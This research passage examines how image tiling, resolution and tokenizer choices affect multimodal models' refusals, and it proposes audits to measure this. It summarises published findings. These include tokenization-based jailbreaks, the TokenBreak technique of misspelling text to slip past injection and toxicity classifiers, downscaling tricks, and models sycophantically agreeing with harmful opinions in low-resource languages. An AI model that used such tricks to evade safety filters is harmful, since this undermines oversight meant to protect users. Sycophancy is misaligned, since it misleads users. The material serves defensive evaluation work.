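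A less compute-intensive test keeps the language model frozen and trains only the projector. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) shows that this can work even with very large models, using a 50-million-parameter projector to connect an image encoder to the 743-billion-parameter language model GLM-5.2. Because the language model's weights don't change, every variant gives the same distribution of answers to text-only requests. If two variants then respond differently to a harmful request with a blank image attached, the difference must come from the image tokens. The result would apply directly only to models built this way. Most developers also train the language model on images, which could shrink or enlarge the difference.

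## Image resolution and tiling

The number of patches that reach the projector depends on how the image is processed before encoding. Developers handle large images in three main ways: shrinking them to one fixed size, cutting them into tiles, or encoding them at their original size up to a limit. A photograph of a noticeboard, 1,344 by 672 pixels with printed letters 16 pixels tall, will serve as an example.

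### One photograph, three methods

LLaVA-1.5 resizes every image to 336 by 336 pixels. If it pads the photograph to a square first, each side of the photograph shrinks to a quarter of its length. The photograph then covers 24 by 12 patches, so 288 of the 576 tokens represent the noticeboard and the rest represent padding. The letters are 4 pixels tall, and a five-letter word fits into about one patch. Cropping the photograph to a square instead would leave the letters 8 pixels tall but remove half the noticeboard.

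InternVL3.5 cuts images into 448-pixel tiles of 256 tokens each. Its code searches for a grid with the same proportions as the image. With a limit of 12 tiles, the 2-by-1 and 4-by-2 grids both match. The code uses the larger grid if the image has more than half as many pixels as that grid. This photograph has 56%, so the code enlarges it to 1,792 by 896 pixels and cuts it into eight tiles. It also adds a thumbnail of the whole picture, for a total of nine squares and 2,304 tokens.

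Qwen2.5-VL encodes the photograph at its native size. Each token covers 28 by 28 pixels, so the photograph becomes a 48 by 24 grid of 1,152 tokens.

| Method | Size of the photograph after resizing | Image tokens | Height of the letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed square with padding | 336 × 168 | 576 (half padding) | 4 pixels |
| Fixed square with cropping | 336 × 336 (half the picture lost) | 576 | 8 pixels |
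| Tiles, limit of 12 | 1,792 × 896 | 2,304 | 21 pixels |
| Tiles, limit of 6 | 896 × 448 | 768 | 11 pixels |
| Native size, limit of 2,048 tokens | 1,344 × 672 | 1,152 | 16 pixels |
| Native size, limit of 512 tokens | 896 × 448 | 512 | 11 pixels |

Enlarging the letters to 21 pixels adds no detail, but shrinking them to 4 probably makes them unreadable. In *Know When to Zoom*, Vohra and Xu (2026) tested how well seven current models could read random five-character codes. On the smallest images, capital letters had to be about 4 to 6 pixels tall for the models to read half the codes. LLaVA-1.5 is much older, so it is unlikely to do better.

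### Limits and filters

The table shows that a tile or pixel limit can matter as much as the method. Small differences in image size can matter too. Under InternVL's rule, a photograph of 1,268 by 634 pixels gets eight tiles (2,304 tokens), while one of 1,266 by 633 pixels gets two (768 tokens).

Minimum sizes have a similar effect. *PACE* (2026) tests a native-size model in two set-ups, one that allows between 256 and 2,048 tokens per image and one that brings every image to 2,048. The noticeboard would take 1,152 tokens in the first and 2,048 in the second.

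Companies that host models set their own limits. Newer Claude models shrink an image until its long side is at most 2,576 pixels and it fits into 4,784 tokens. Gemini has four settings, with limits from 280 to 2,240 tokens. For the two OpenAI models that Vohra and Xu tested, the default setting keeps images at full size but rejects very large ones. Google does not say how many pixels a Gemini token covers, and OpenAI's guide did not cover those two models, so Vohra and Xu worked out the rules by experiment.

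The resampling filter is the rule for calculating each pixel of the resized image from the original pixels. Suppose a letter has a black stroke one pixel wide on white paper, and the image shrinks to a quarter of its width. A filter that keeps every fourth pixel either keeps the stroke fully black or drops it, depending on where it falls. A filter that averages each group of four always leaves a pale grey stroke at 75% of full brightness. Common filters such as bicubic and Lanczos use weighted averages. Bicubic resizing looks much like a slight blur, according to *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026).

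Some papers name their resampling filter. For example, *A Comparative Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models for 2D Object Detection* (2026) used Lanczos to reduce false patterns. NVIDIA's *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano V2 VL* (2025) gives the tile size and the limit for its tiling but doesn't name a filter. The omission could matter, because *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) found that resampling and spatial changes strongly affect accuracy. Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026) also note in *Certified Interface Aliases* that security researchers have shown that downscaling can change what a deployed system reads from an image.

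### Harmful text that becomes legible

A harmful instruction written in an image can affect a model's answer only if the model can read it. On a canvas of 8,000 by 6,000 pixels, Gemini 3.8 Flash needed letters 26.7 pixels tall at its lowest resolution setting and 10.8 pixels tall at its highest. The same model would therefore usually be able to read a message in 16-pixel letters at the highest setting but not the lowest, with no change to its weights.

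For Claude, shrinking the image explains almost the whole effect. On that canvas, the current limit keeps 1.74 times as many pixels per side as the limit for older Claude models. When Vohra and Xu applied the older limit to Claude Haiku 5.5, the model needed letters 1.73 times as tall as under the current limit.

In Li and colleagues' study, models refused more often when they could read more of the harmful text in an image. Higher resolution might therefore make a strict model refuse more, but it might also lead a model with little safety training to follow an instruction that it could not read before. The study did not vary resolution, so both predictions are untested.

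Illegible text also complicates scoring. When a detail was lost, Claude and Gemini responded about half the time that they could not tell. Gemini gave a confident wrong answer in 43 to 48% of such cases, and Claude in 5 to 9%. A judge that counts every "I can't" as a refusal would make the low-resolution setting look safer than it is. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) uses a better scheme, which labels refusals due to missing visual evidence separately from other refusals and counts how many items change labels when the conditions change.

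### More image tokens in the context

Extra image tokens might change refusals even if they carry no information. The only direct evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who found that a larger blank image raised refusals by 16 points on one model.

Studies of accuracy suggest possible reasons. With more image tokens, a language model may spread its attention more thinly over the ones that matter. Schild and de Melo (2026) tested this in *Can't Find Waldo* by placing pictures on larger white canvases. Extending the canvas in both directions reduced accuracy by at most 10%, while extending it in one direction reduced accuracy by 5 to 18%, despite adding fewer tokens. If the number of tokens were the main problem, extending the canvas in both directions should have reduced accuracy more. Schild and de Melo conclude that long, thin images cause a separate problem, because they put patches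 in positions that were rare in training.

Vohra and Xu's results for Qwen3.8-27B also suggest an effect beyond shrinking. The hosting service passed on their three smaller canvases at full size, but the letter size the model needed still rose from 5.4 to 9.0 pixels as the canvas grew. A higher pixel limit could therefore preserve a harmful message but make it harder for the model to find.

### Objects cut by tile borders

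With eight tiles, the borders cross the noticeboard at 336, 672 and 1,008 pixels from the left and at 336 pixels from the top. An object in the exact centre is split across four tiles. The encoder processes each tile separately, so the language model has to combine the pieces or rely on the thumbnail. Nemotron's tiles do not overlap, unlike Vohra and Xu's, which overlap by a tenth.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLaVA-UHD v3*, trained one model on tiled images and another on images at native size, using the same encoder, language model and data. The tiled model averaged 67.5% on general benchmarks and the native-size model 69.6%. On ShapeGrid, a test of spatial perception with geometric shapes, the tiled model scored 62.6% and the native-size model 73.6%. In a version of ShapeGrid that asked where objects lay relative to the centre, the tiled model did worst on objects directly above,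 below, left or right of the centre.

The experiment by Sun and colleagues is evidence that tiling makes it harder for a model to relate one part of an image to another. This weakness could affect how the model handles requests whose harm depends on how two objects relate. The experiment provides little evidence about objects cut by tile borders, because Sun and colleagues arranged the shapes to fit the tiles. No published study appears to have tested whether a model refuses less often when a tile border cuts through a dangerous object.

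### Accuracy across resolutions

The broadest test of stability across image sizes is Res-Bench, which Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Res-Bench*, built from 1,200 questions. They resized each image to 12 sizes, from 112 to 1,344 pixels on the long side. Besides average accuracy, they report the rank correlation ρ between size and accuracy, and a measure of fluctuation called absolute continuous error:

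ACE = Σ |accuracy at size i+1 − accuracy at size i|

RCE, the relative version of ACE, is ACE divided by average accuracy. The table gives ACE in percentage points. The last column shows what remains after subtracting the overall gain between the smallest and largest sizes.

| Model | Method | Average accuracy | ρ | ACE | ACE minus overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | Native size | 54.7% | 0.95 | 29.9 | 6.2 |
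| Kimi-VL | Native size | 51.9% | 0.95 | 22.6 | 2.2 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | Tiles | 51.9% | 0.94 | 15.9 | 4.1 |
| InternVL2.5 | Tiles | 52.7% | 0.91 | 17.0 | 1.7 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | Tiles | 51.0% | 1.00 | 22.2 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | Not disclosed | 52.6% | 0.97 | 15.7 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Not disclosed | 56.1% | 0.90 | 20.1 | 2.6 |

Li, Wang and colleagues conclude that native-size models reach higher peak accuracy but are less robust than tiled ones. The evidence for this is weak, because Kimi-VL and MiniCPM-o have almost the same ACE despite using different methods, and the models also differ in encoder, language model and training data.

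ACE also penalises a model for using extra detail. MiniCPM-o's accuracy rose or stayed level at every step, going from 36.3% to 58.5%, so its ACE of 22.2 is its total improvement. The last column counts only the reversals, and on that measure the two methods no longer differ clearly.

According to the fitted trend lines, adding 1,000 pixels to an image's long side raises accuracy by about 37 points for reading text but only 2 points for recognising the general scene. Resolution settings are therefore more likely to affect how well a model reads harmful text in an image than how well it recognises a harmful scene.

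*Towards Adversarially Robust Vision-Language Models* (2024) tested whether higher resolution protects against images altered to cause wrong answers. It paired Vicuna with CLIP encoders for 224 and 336 pixels, and with SigLIP encoders for 224 and 384. Under the strongest of three attacks, the 336-pixel CLIP version did better than the 224-pixel one on five of six tasks. Its score on OK-VQA, whose questions need outside knowledge, was 15.7, up from 10.1. The 384-pixel SigLIP version did better on three tasks and worse on three. On unaltered images, the higher resolution added 16 points to the SigLIP version's score for reading text but nothing to the CLIP version's.

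Higher resolution thus had no consistent effect on robustness, even in models with the same language model. Neither this experiment nor Res-Bench measured refusals.

### Retraining with a different scheme

In NVIDIA's comparison, the two variants come closest to being indistinguishable on capability benchmarks. NVIDIA trained Nemotron through the first two stages of training twice, once with tiled images and once with images at native size. Averaged over ten benchmarks, the tiled version scored 75.0 and the native-size version 74.8.

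The two versions differed more in reading than in their average scores. On OCRBench-V2, which tests reading text in images, the tiled version scored 3.8 points higher in English and 4.8 points lower in Chinese. If the versions refuse English requests written in images at different rates, the cause could therefore be unequal reading ability. The native-size version also used a different method to compress its tokens, and the team reported the best of ten checkpoints for each version, so both scores partly reflect luck.

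Other comparisons found a clearer advantage for processing images at native size. In *Native Visual Understanding* (2025), the tiled model performed worse than the native-size model even when both used the same encoder, especially on documents and other tasks that need fine detail. Developers can also keep the tiling scheme and retrain with a different tile limit, as *Text-Guided Semantic Image Encoder* (2025) did with limits of two, four and eight tiles. All of these studies tested only capability.

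### An audit that needs no training

Image settings are the easiest of the four defaults to audit, because a developer can change them on a finished model and stay within the range it was trained on. For example, a model trained with up to 12 tiles was trained on images cut into two tiles and into eight. Changing the encoder layer, however, gives the language model vectors unlike those it was trained on.

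Lin, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Right, Answering Wrong*, used this approach to study whether models answer correctly. They resized images by one pixel, either across a point where the tiling or token grid changes or just beside it. Across seven models and four benchmarks, resizes that crossed such a point changed whether the answer was correct 5.6 percentage points more often than those that didn't. They then kept the image fixed and changed only the tiling or grid. In all four model families tested, this changed 3.6 to 7.9 percentage points more answers than the one-pixel resize alone.

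In 178 of 300 errors caused by switching settings, the model transcribed the relevant text correctly when told what to read. Asking a model to transcribe an image is therefore not a complete check, since the model might be able to read a harmful instruction at both settings but let it influence the answer at only one.

A version for refusals could work as follows:

1. Choose tile limits within the training range, such as 6 and 12 for a model trained with up to 12. Choose two common averaging filters, such as bicubic and Lanczos. Training may have used only one of them, but the photographs in the training data had probably been through many others.
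2. Record the number of tokens for every request. Limits of 8 and 12 give the noticeboard photograph the same eight tiles, so any change in the answer is random variation.
3. Send each request under all settings in one session, and repeat the default setting.
4. Count the decisions that change in each direction, and apply the exact McNemar test.

Different inputs help to separate the three possible causes:

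| Possible cause | Input | Expected pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Legibility | A harmful request written in the image at several letter heights | Decisions change mainly for small letters |
| Number of tokens | Harmful and borderline text with a large blank image | Decisions change although there is nothing to read |
| Cut objects | The same picture, shifted so that a border does or does not cross the object | Decisions depend on the shift, with the number of tiles unchanged |

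Suppose lowering the tile limit changes 32 of 300 decisions, 24 from refusing to answering and 8 from answering to refusing. The refusal rate falls by 5.3 points, and the test gives p = 0.007. If rerunning the default setting also changes about 30 decisions, but equally in both directions, the lower limit has made refusals less frequent without making individual decisions less stable.

Running 300 requests under each combination of two limits and two filters produces 1,200 responses, and the repeat adds 300. By comparison, the first two stages of Nemotron's full training took about 2,100 node-hours, where a node is a server with several GPUs.

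An operator can use the audit with fixed weights to find out whether changing a setting on this model would change what it refuses. As with the other defaults, a developer has to retrain the model with another tiling scheme to find out whether that scheme would have led to different refusals.

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published study of either kind that measures refusals.

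## The tokenizer

The tokenizer in a vision-language model processes typed requests but not requests written inside an image. The choice of tokenizer therefore affects only typed requests, and it matters just as much for models that take no images.

### Four ways to split a word

Byte-pair encoding (BPE), the most common method, starts from single characters or bytes. A program finds the pair of neighbouring symbols that occurs most often in a large sample of text, joins the pair into a new symbol, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. The tokenizer then applies the same joins to new text, in the order the program learned them. Suppose the list of joins is:

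1. a + l → al
2. al + l → all
3. i + t → it
4. c + a → ca
5. ca + p → cap
6. cap + it → capit
7. capit + al → capital

The word "capital" becomes a single token. In the misspelling "capitall", the second join turns the last three letters into "all", which leaves no "al" for the seventh join. The misspelling is therefore split into "capit" and "all", neither of which is closely related in meaning to "capital".

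WordPiece builds its vocabulary in a similar way, but chooses the joins that most raise the probability of the sample text. It keeps only the finished vocabulary. To split a word, it takes the longest entry that matches the start, then repeats this with the rest. For example, "Capitall" becomes "capital" and "l".

Unigram works in the opposite direction. It starts with a very large vocabulary, removes the least useful entries and gives each remaining one a probability. It then splits a word into the tokens whose probabilities have the highest product. For "capitall", if "capital" has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and "l" 1 in 1,000, splitting it into "capital" and "l" scores 1 in 10 million. If "capit" has a probability of 1 in a million and "all" 1 in 1,000, splitting it into "capit" and "all" scores 1 in a billion, so Unigram also keeps "capital" whole.

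A byte-level tokenizer such as ByT5's has no learned vocabulary. "Capital" is seven tokens and "capitall" is the same seven plus one more.

Altıntaş and colleagues found that most of the tokenizers they tested split the misspelling "capitall" into "capit" and "all", while mBERT (WordPiece) and XGLM (Unigram) kept the original word "capital" intact. An error in the middle of a word is harder for tokenizers to handle. When "doctor" is misspelled as "doctro", mBERT splits it into "doc" and "tro", GPT-2 into "doct" and "ro", and Llama 3.2 into "do", "ct" and "ro".

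### Rules that apply before the split

Most tokenizers first cut text into chunks, usually at spaces and punctuation, and never join symbols across a cut. "New York" therefore can't become one token, however common it is. GPT-2's rules cut "we'll" into "we" and "'ll", while BLOOM's allow it to stay whole. Llama 3.2 first cuts the number 12345 into 123 and 45, while Qwen3 makes every digit a separate token.

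These rules can work much worse for some languages than for others. *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (2026) describes a pre-splitting defect that breaks up words in abugidas, scripts such as Devanagari that write many vowels as marks attached to consonants. The defect doesn't affect Latin, Cyrillic, Korean or Chinese text, so speakers of those languages wouldn't notice it. Developers may blame the extra tokens on a shortage of training text and spend money on more data, which can't fix the problem.

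Some tokenizers also normalize text, replacing different encodings of a character with a single one. An "é" can be encoded as one symbol or as an "e" followed by an accent, and without normalization the two produce different tokens although they look identical. XGLM uses a strong form of normalization called NFKC, which also turns decorative characters, such as circled or superscript ones, into plain ones. The disadvantage is that the model can't distinguish m² from m2.

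### Fourteen models with different tokenizers

TokSuite is the closest thing to a controlled test of any of the four defaults. Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 language models with the same architecture, each with a different existing tokenizer. Each model has about 1 billion parameters, not counting its vocabulary tables, and was trained on about 105 billion tokens from the same sources. English made up 40% of the tokens, and Chinese, Farsi, Italian and Turkish 15% each. The models also started from the same weights, including the same vector for any entry their tokenizers shared, such as "dog".

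The team wrote 40 easy questions, such as completing "The capital of France is", and had native speakers translate them into the other four languages. They added small sets of arithmetic and science questions. Native speakers then altered the questions in ways that real users might, for example by making typing errors, leaving out accents or using a foreign keyboard. This produced almost 5,000 items. Each model's answer was the option it gave the highest probability, adjusted for length.

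The measure of robustness is the relative drop in accuracy:

drop = (accuracy on unaltered questions − accuracy on altered questions) / accuracy on unaltered questions

A model that falls from 80% to 60% has a drop of 0.25. The table shows nine of the 14 tokenizers.

| Tokenizer | Method | Vocabulary | Accuracy, unaltered | Drop, English spelling and grammar errors | Drop, decorative characters | Average drop |
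|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokenMonster | Its own | 32,000 | 76% | 0.08 | 0.51 | 0.17 |
| ByT5 | Bytes | 259 | 80% | 0.04 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| XGLM | Unigram | 256,008 | 86% | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Comma | BPE | 64,000 | 84% | 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.22 |
| mBERT | WordPiece | 110,000 | 83% | 0.11 | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| GPT-2 | BPE | 50,257 | 84% | 0.07 | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.2 | BPE | 128,256 | 87% | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.26 |
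| Qwen3 | BPE | 151,646 | 88% | 0.14 | 0.57 | 0.26 |
| Tekken | BPE | 130,000 | 85% | 0.18 | 0.54 | 0.27 |

TokenMonster had the smallest average drop, although its vocabulary is small and comes only from English text. Altıntaş and colleagues suggest this is because it splits the same word more consistently. For example, many tokenizers have separate entries for "hello" with and without a space in front, while TokenMonster treats them alike.

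The relative drop makes TokenMonster look better than it is, though, because it had the lowest accuracy on unaltered questions. Reducing each model's unaltered accuracy by its average drop gives an accuracy on altered questions of roughly 63% for TokenMonster and 64% for Llama 3.2, so a user who makes typing errors would get about as many right answers from either.

XGLM's good result comes almost entirely from its normalization. Without the decorative characters, its average drop would be 0.23, the same as Llama 3.2's.

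### How much of this is due to the tokenizer?

Altıntaş and colleagues conclude that tokenizer design affects robustness more than model size, training time or data does. In the models they trained with the Llama 3.2 tokenizer, the average drop in accuracy when questions were altered was 0.26 at 300 million and 1 billion parameters and 0.22 at 7 billion, while accuracy on unaltered questions rose from 78% to 93%.

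Size mattered more for the errors users make most often. For English typing errors and similar noise, the drop shrank from 0.20 in the smallest model to 0.09 in the largest. Longer training also seems to help. Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, which was trained for far longer, had a drop of 0.08 on this noise, compared with 0.15 for the TokSuite model with the same tokenizer.

The models also trained on different amounts of text. With the number of tokens held equal, ByT5's model trained on 100 GB and XGLM's on 477 GB. As a control, the team retrained four models on identical text:

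| Tokenizer | Average drop, equal tokens | Average drop, equal text |
|---|---|---|
| Comma | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Llama 3.2 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 | 0.26 | 0.25 |

Altıntaş and colleagues take this as evidence that the amount of text doesn't explain robustness. The general level did stay about the same, but Comma's clear lead disappeared, and the gap between the best and worst of the four shrank from 0.04 to 0.02. The control also left out TokenMonster and ByT5, which had trained on the least text.

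Results also vary with a model's random starting weights. Two more models with the Llama 3.2 tokenizer, trained from different starting weights, had average drops of 0.24 and 0.27. Nine of the 14 tokenizers fall between those values, so their ranking could easily change if the models were retrained from new starting weights. TokenMonster's average drop of 0.17 is well below that range and probably reflects a real difference. The team's significance tests account only for variation between questions, not between training runs.

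Even a real difference is hard to trace to one feature, because existing tokenizers differ in method, vocabulary size, normalization and pre-splitting all at once. The number of tokens per word, the usual measure of a tokenizer's efficiency, did not predict robustness. *TokEval* (2026), a later comparison, found that more tokens per word correlated with slightly worse text prediction in the languages the models were trained on.

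The models also don't meet the standard for equal capability, since their accuracy on unaltered questions ranged from 76% to 88%. Choosing between TokenMonster and Qwen3 is therefore a trade-off rather than underspecification.

For safety, the main limitation is that TokSuite's models are base models, which only predict text and have had no safety training. The benchmark consists of multiple-choice questions and measures whether a model still correctly identifies, for example, the capital of France when the question contains a typing error, but not whether it still refuses a harmful request.

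### Refusals learned from one way of splitting

A text can usually be split into tokens in many ways. "Capital" has six gaps between its letters, which allows 2⁶ = 64 splits if every piece is in the vocabulary. The tokenizer always produces the same one, called the standard split, and safety training uses only that split. Whether the model refuses the same request in another split therefore depends on how well it generalises, as it does with an unfamiliar encoder layer.

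Models still understand text well when it is split into tokens in unfamiliar ways. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and Ahia, 2025) tested models on 20 benchmarks using randomly split text. The best instruction-tuned models kept 93.4% of their usual performance with random splits and 90.8% when every character was a separate token. The models treated the unusual splits as if they contained misspellings.

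Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck (2025) found in *Adversarial Tokenization* that splitting a harmful request into different tokens, without changing its text, can get past a model's refusals. A model could give a harmful answer if it still understands the request but no longer recognises it as one to refuse.

People who can only send text to a hosted model don't control how it splits their words. But Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) point out in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* that non-standard splits also arise without an attacker. Developers sometimes remove unused vocabulary entries from a finished model or adapt its tokenizer to a new language, and the model then receives familiar text in unfamiliar pieces. A developer who makes either change after safety training should retest the model's refusals.

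Ghosh and Jyothi also show that English results are too optimistic for other languages. Across 27 languages, replacing the standard split with random ones reduced accuracy by 23.7% on Llama-3.1-8B, 11.4% on Qwen3-8B and 9.9% on Gemma-3-12B. Accuracy fell more in languages that the tokenizer already cuts into many pieces. Fine-tuning on several splits of the same text made the models more robust, and fine-tuning on English alone also helped in other languages. The same approach might make refusals more robust, but Ghosh and Jyothi measured only accuracy.

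### Filters with a different tokenizer

Many companies run a small classifier in front of the language model to catch harmful or manipulative text. This filter has its own tokenizer, so a misspelling may cause the filter to split a word into different tokens but have little effect on how the language model interprets the word.

In *The TokenBreak Attack* (2025), Evans, Schulz and Yeung of the security company HiddenLayer tested classifiers for spam, toxic text and prompt injection (instructions hidden in a model's input) on slightly misspelled text. Classifiers with BPE or WordPiece tokenizers missed some text that they had caught when it was spelled normally, while those with Unigram tokenizers did not. In a demonstration, the language model behind the classifier responded to the altered text as it did to the original, though its output was not harmful.

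Evans and colleagues recommend classifiers with Unigram tokenizers. These may help because Unigram often keeps a familiar word whole when a misspelling adds a letter, as it did with "capital" in "capitall". But WordPiece did the same, so the benefit depends on the kind of misspelling.

The comparison also can't separate the tokenizer's effect from that of the rest of the classifier. The Unigram models were all from the DeBERTa family, while the vulnerable ones were BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, and these families also differ in architecture and training. TokSuite gives Unigram only weak support. XGLM's drop on noisy text was 0.12 in English, slightly better than the 0.15 average, and 0.22 in other languages, slightly worse than the 0.21 average. These classifiers are small, so a developer could test the tokenizer's effect directly by training the same classifier with each type of tokenizer.

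### Languages that tokenizers split unevenly

Tokenizers are usually trained on text that is mostly in widely used languages, so they split words in other languages into more tokens. In TokSuite, GPT-2's tokenizer averages 1.3 tokens per word in English and 4.9 in Farsi. If splitting words into more tokens weakens refusals, models should be less safe in the languages with the most tokens per word.

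In *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) found that general-purpose models such as Mistral and Qwen were more sycophantic in languages with more tokens per word. They tested six open models in 38 languages on prompts that invited agreement with a biased or harmful opinion. For each prompt, they compared the probabilities of two prepared replies, one agreeing and one declining or disagreeing. Mistral 7B favoured the agreeing reply 28.0% of the time in widely used languages and 57.2% of the time in languages almost absent from its training. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 24.1% and 35.2%.

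This is a correlation, though Shah and colleagues describe it as causal evidence that safety depends on the vocabulary. A language with little text on the web gets both a poor vocabulary and little training. Their main example, Sarvam-M, does well in Indian languages and badly in Khmer and Lao, but its developers gave it both a suitable tokenizer and more training data for those Indian languages. *The Token Tax* (2025) reports a similar result more cautiously. Accuracy fell as tokens per word rose in all 50 of its comparisons, but it notes that scarce training data probably accounts for part of this.

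A model that understood nothing would choose the agreeing reply about half the time if nothing else favoured either one, so the average rates of 35% to 57% for the least-supported languages could partly reflect poor comprehension. Guessing alone doesn't explain why some models exceeded 70% on dangerous topics in languages such as Khmer and Lao. But the measure averages probabilities over tokens, so the way a tokenizer splits each reply can also shift the result.

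Weaker refusals may have a cause other than fragmentation. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) reports that models refuse fewer harmful requests in less-supported languages even when their internal vectors still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. If fragmentation had destroyed the meaning of the request, that distinction should have disappeared. Safety training in English may instead have failed to connect the distinction to a refusal in other languages. However, *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) warns that heavy fragmentation, especially in Amharic, probably distorts this kind of internal measurement.

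*IndicSafe* (2026) argues that the tokenizer's coverage of scripts does not explain safety differences between 12 South Asian languages, because two multilingual tokenizers could represent every word in its prompts. This is weak evidence, since neither tokenizer belongs to the chat models the paper tested, and a tokenizer can represent a word while still cutting it into many pieces. Less-supported languages also don't always get fewer refusals. Mistral 7B refused 61.6% of the prompts in Punjabi, its highest rate, compared with 30.4% in Bengali.

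### A proposed test of refusals

No published study appears to have compared refusals in models that differ only in their tokenizer. The following test is a proposal:

1. Take the 14 TokSuite models and the two extra models with the Llama 3.2 tokenizer. Give them all the same instruction and safety training.
2. Collect harmful requests and borderline harmless ones, and make a misspelled copy of each. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) provides a suitable program, MulTypo, which imitates slips on the keyboard layout of each language.
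3. Send both copies to every model, and show the judge only the correct spelling, so that its own tokenizer doesn't affect the labels.
4. Calculate the relative drop in the refusal rate for harmful requests, using TokSuite's formula with refusals in place of correct answers.

Safety training took Chang and colleagues about 30 GPU-hours for a model of this size, so 16 models would take about 480 GPU-hours. Starting from the existing models avoids pretraining, which took much more compute (three to five days on eight GPUs for each model).

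These invented results show how to interpret the formula:

| Tokenizer | Harmful requests refused, clean | Harmful requests refused, misspelled | Relative drop | Harmless requests refused, clean and misspelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 81% | 0.10 | 6%, 6% |
| B | 90% | 63% | 0.30 | 6%, 5% |
| C | 60% | 54% | 0.10 | 3%, 3% |

A and B look equally safe on clean text and differ only on the misspelled requests. A and C have the same relative drop, but C fails to refuse 46% of the misspelled harmful requests, compared with 19% for A. Even A's small drop almost doubles the share of harmful requests it doesn't refuse, from 10% to 19%. The developer should therefore report the rates along with the drop.

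The three models with the Llama 3.2 tokenizer show how much the drop varies between training runs. Suppose their drops are 0.08, 0.12 and 0.16, which gives a standard deviation of 0.04. If drops with other tokenizers vary as much, the difference between one run of A and one run of B has a standard error of 0.057. The observed difference of 0.20 is 3.5 standard errors, but with only three runs to estimate the variation, it would have to be 4.3 standard errors to be significant at the 5% level. A gap of this size would justify pretraining more models with those two tokenizers.

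A misspelling can also reduce refusals by making a request harder to understand. In TokSuite, changing "week" to "weak" made 6 of the 14 models answer wrongly, although both words are single tokens. The test should leave out misspellings that produce another real word, and include harmless tasks with the same kinds of misspelling to check whether the model still understands them.

The developer can test whether the splitting itself matters by comparing models whose tokenizers split the same misspelling differently. Changing "doctor" to "doctro" adds two tokens in Llama 3.2, one in GPT-2 and none in Comma, which already splits the correct spelling in two. If the extra tokens weaken refusals, each model should fail more often on the requests where misspellings add more tokens under its own tokenizer. If the models all fail on the same requests however their tokenizers split them, the tokenizer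 is probably not the cause.

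## Acting on what an audit finds

An audit estimates the difference between two variants, with an interval that allows for variation between training runs. The right next step for a developer depends on where the interval lies and whether the variants are equally capable. In the invented examples below, the developer decided beforehand that a 3-point difference in attack success would matter. Positive numbers mean the alternative is safer than the default.

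| Outcome | 90% interval for the difference | Capability | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| No difference that matters | −1 to +2 points | Equivalent | Keep the default |
| Clear difference | +4 to +12 points | Equivalent | Switch to the alternative |
| Clear difference with a cost | +4 to +12 points | Alternative is 3 points worse | Look for a cheaper way to get the same safety |
| Undetermined | −2 to +10 points | Equivalent | Train more runs, or choose without proof |

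### When the variants look alike

In the first row, the whole interval lies within the margin, so the developer can choose between the variants based on cost or speed. A non-significant difference alone would not justify this, just as it would not for capability scores.

The margin should reflect how people will use the model. If a service gets a million requests a day and 1% of them are harmful, a 3-percentage-point difference in attack success means 300 more harmful answers a day. A developer who finds that unacceptable needs a narrower margin and more training runs.

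The interval in the last row is consistent with no difference or a large one. More runs would narrow it, but the developer may have to decide before those runs finish. If both variants cost the same to build and run, it makes sense to pick the one with the better estimate, because weak evidence is a better reason than habit. Waiting makes sense if switching would take months of engineering work.

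Researchers can easily mistake an undetermined result for no effect. When Zhang and colleagues attached a line drawing to borderline requests, Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 10 percentage points more of them (p = 0.021). A later repeat found an increase of 9 points (p = 0.064), and the team decided to treat the model as almost unaffected. The two similar estimates fit a modest effect at least as well as no effect, so "undetermined" would have been more accurate.

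### Choosing the safer variant

If two variants are equally capable and one is clearly safer, the developer should choose the safer one. The developer should define "safer" before seeing any results. For example, an alternative to the default could count as safer if its average attack success rate is clearly lower on a named set of requests, as labelled by a named judge, and its refusal rate on harmless requests is no more than 2 percentage points higher. An alternative that lowers attack success but refuses far more harmless requests fails this test, and the developer must weigh the trade-off.

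Without a fixed definition, the developer can usually find some measure that favours the preferred variant. With six independent safety measures and no real differences between the variants, the chance that at least one measure favours that variant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26%.

The comparison should also use each design's average across all runs, not its best run. A developer who trains the default once and the alternative eight times gives the alternative eight chances at a lucky result.

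### How the best of eight looks too safe

Suppose a developer trains eight variants, one run each, and tests each on 200 harmful requests. Suppose also that the eight designs are equally safe, and each would average an attack success rate of 20% over many training runs. Runs vary around that average with a standard deviation of 3 points. Testing on only 200 requests adds noise with a standard deviation of 2.8 points, so the measured scores have a standard deviation of √(3² + 2.8²) = 4.1 points.

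The lowest of eight values from a normal distribution is on average 1.42 standard deviations below the mean. If the noise is independent across variants, the winner will score about 20 − 1.42 × 4.1, or 14%.

| Measurement | Expected attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Winner's score on the requests used to choose it | 14% |
| Same checkpoint on fresh requests | 17% |
| New training run of the same design | 20% |

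The winning run did turn out safer than most, but part of its 6-point advantage is luck in the test. The variance between runs is 9 and the variance from testing is 8, so just over half of the advantage remains on fresh requests. With 1,000 fresh requests, the 95% interval around the new score is about ±2.3 points.

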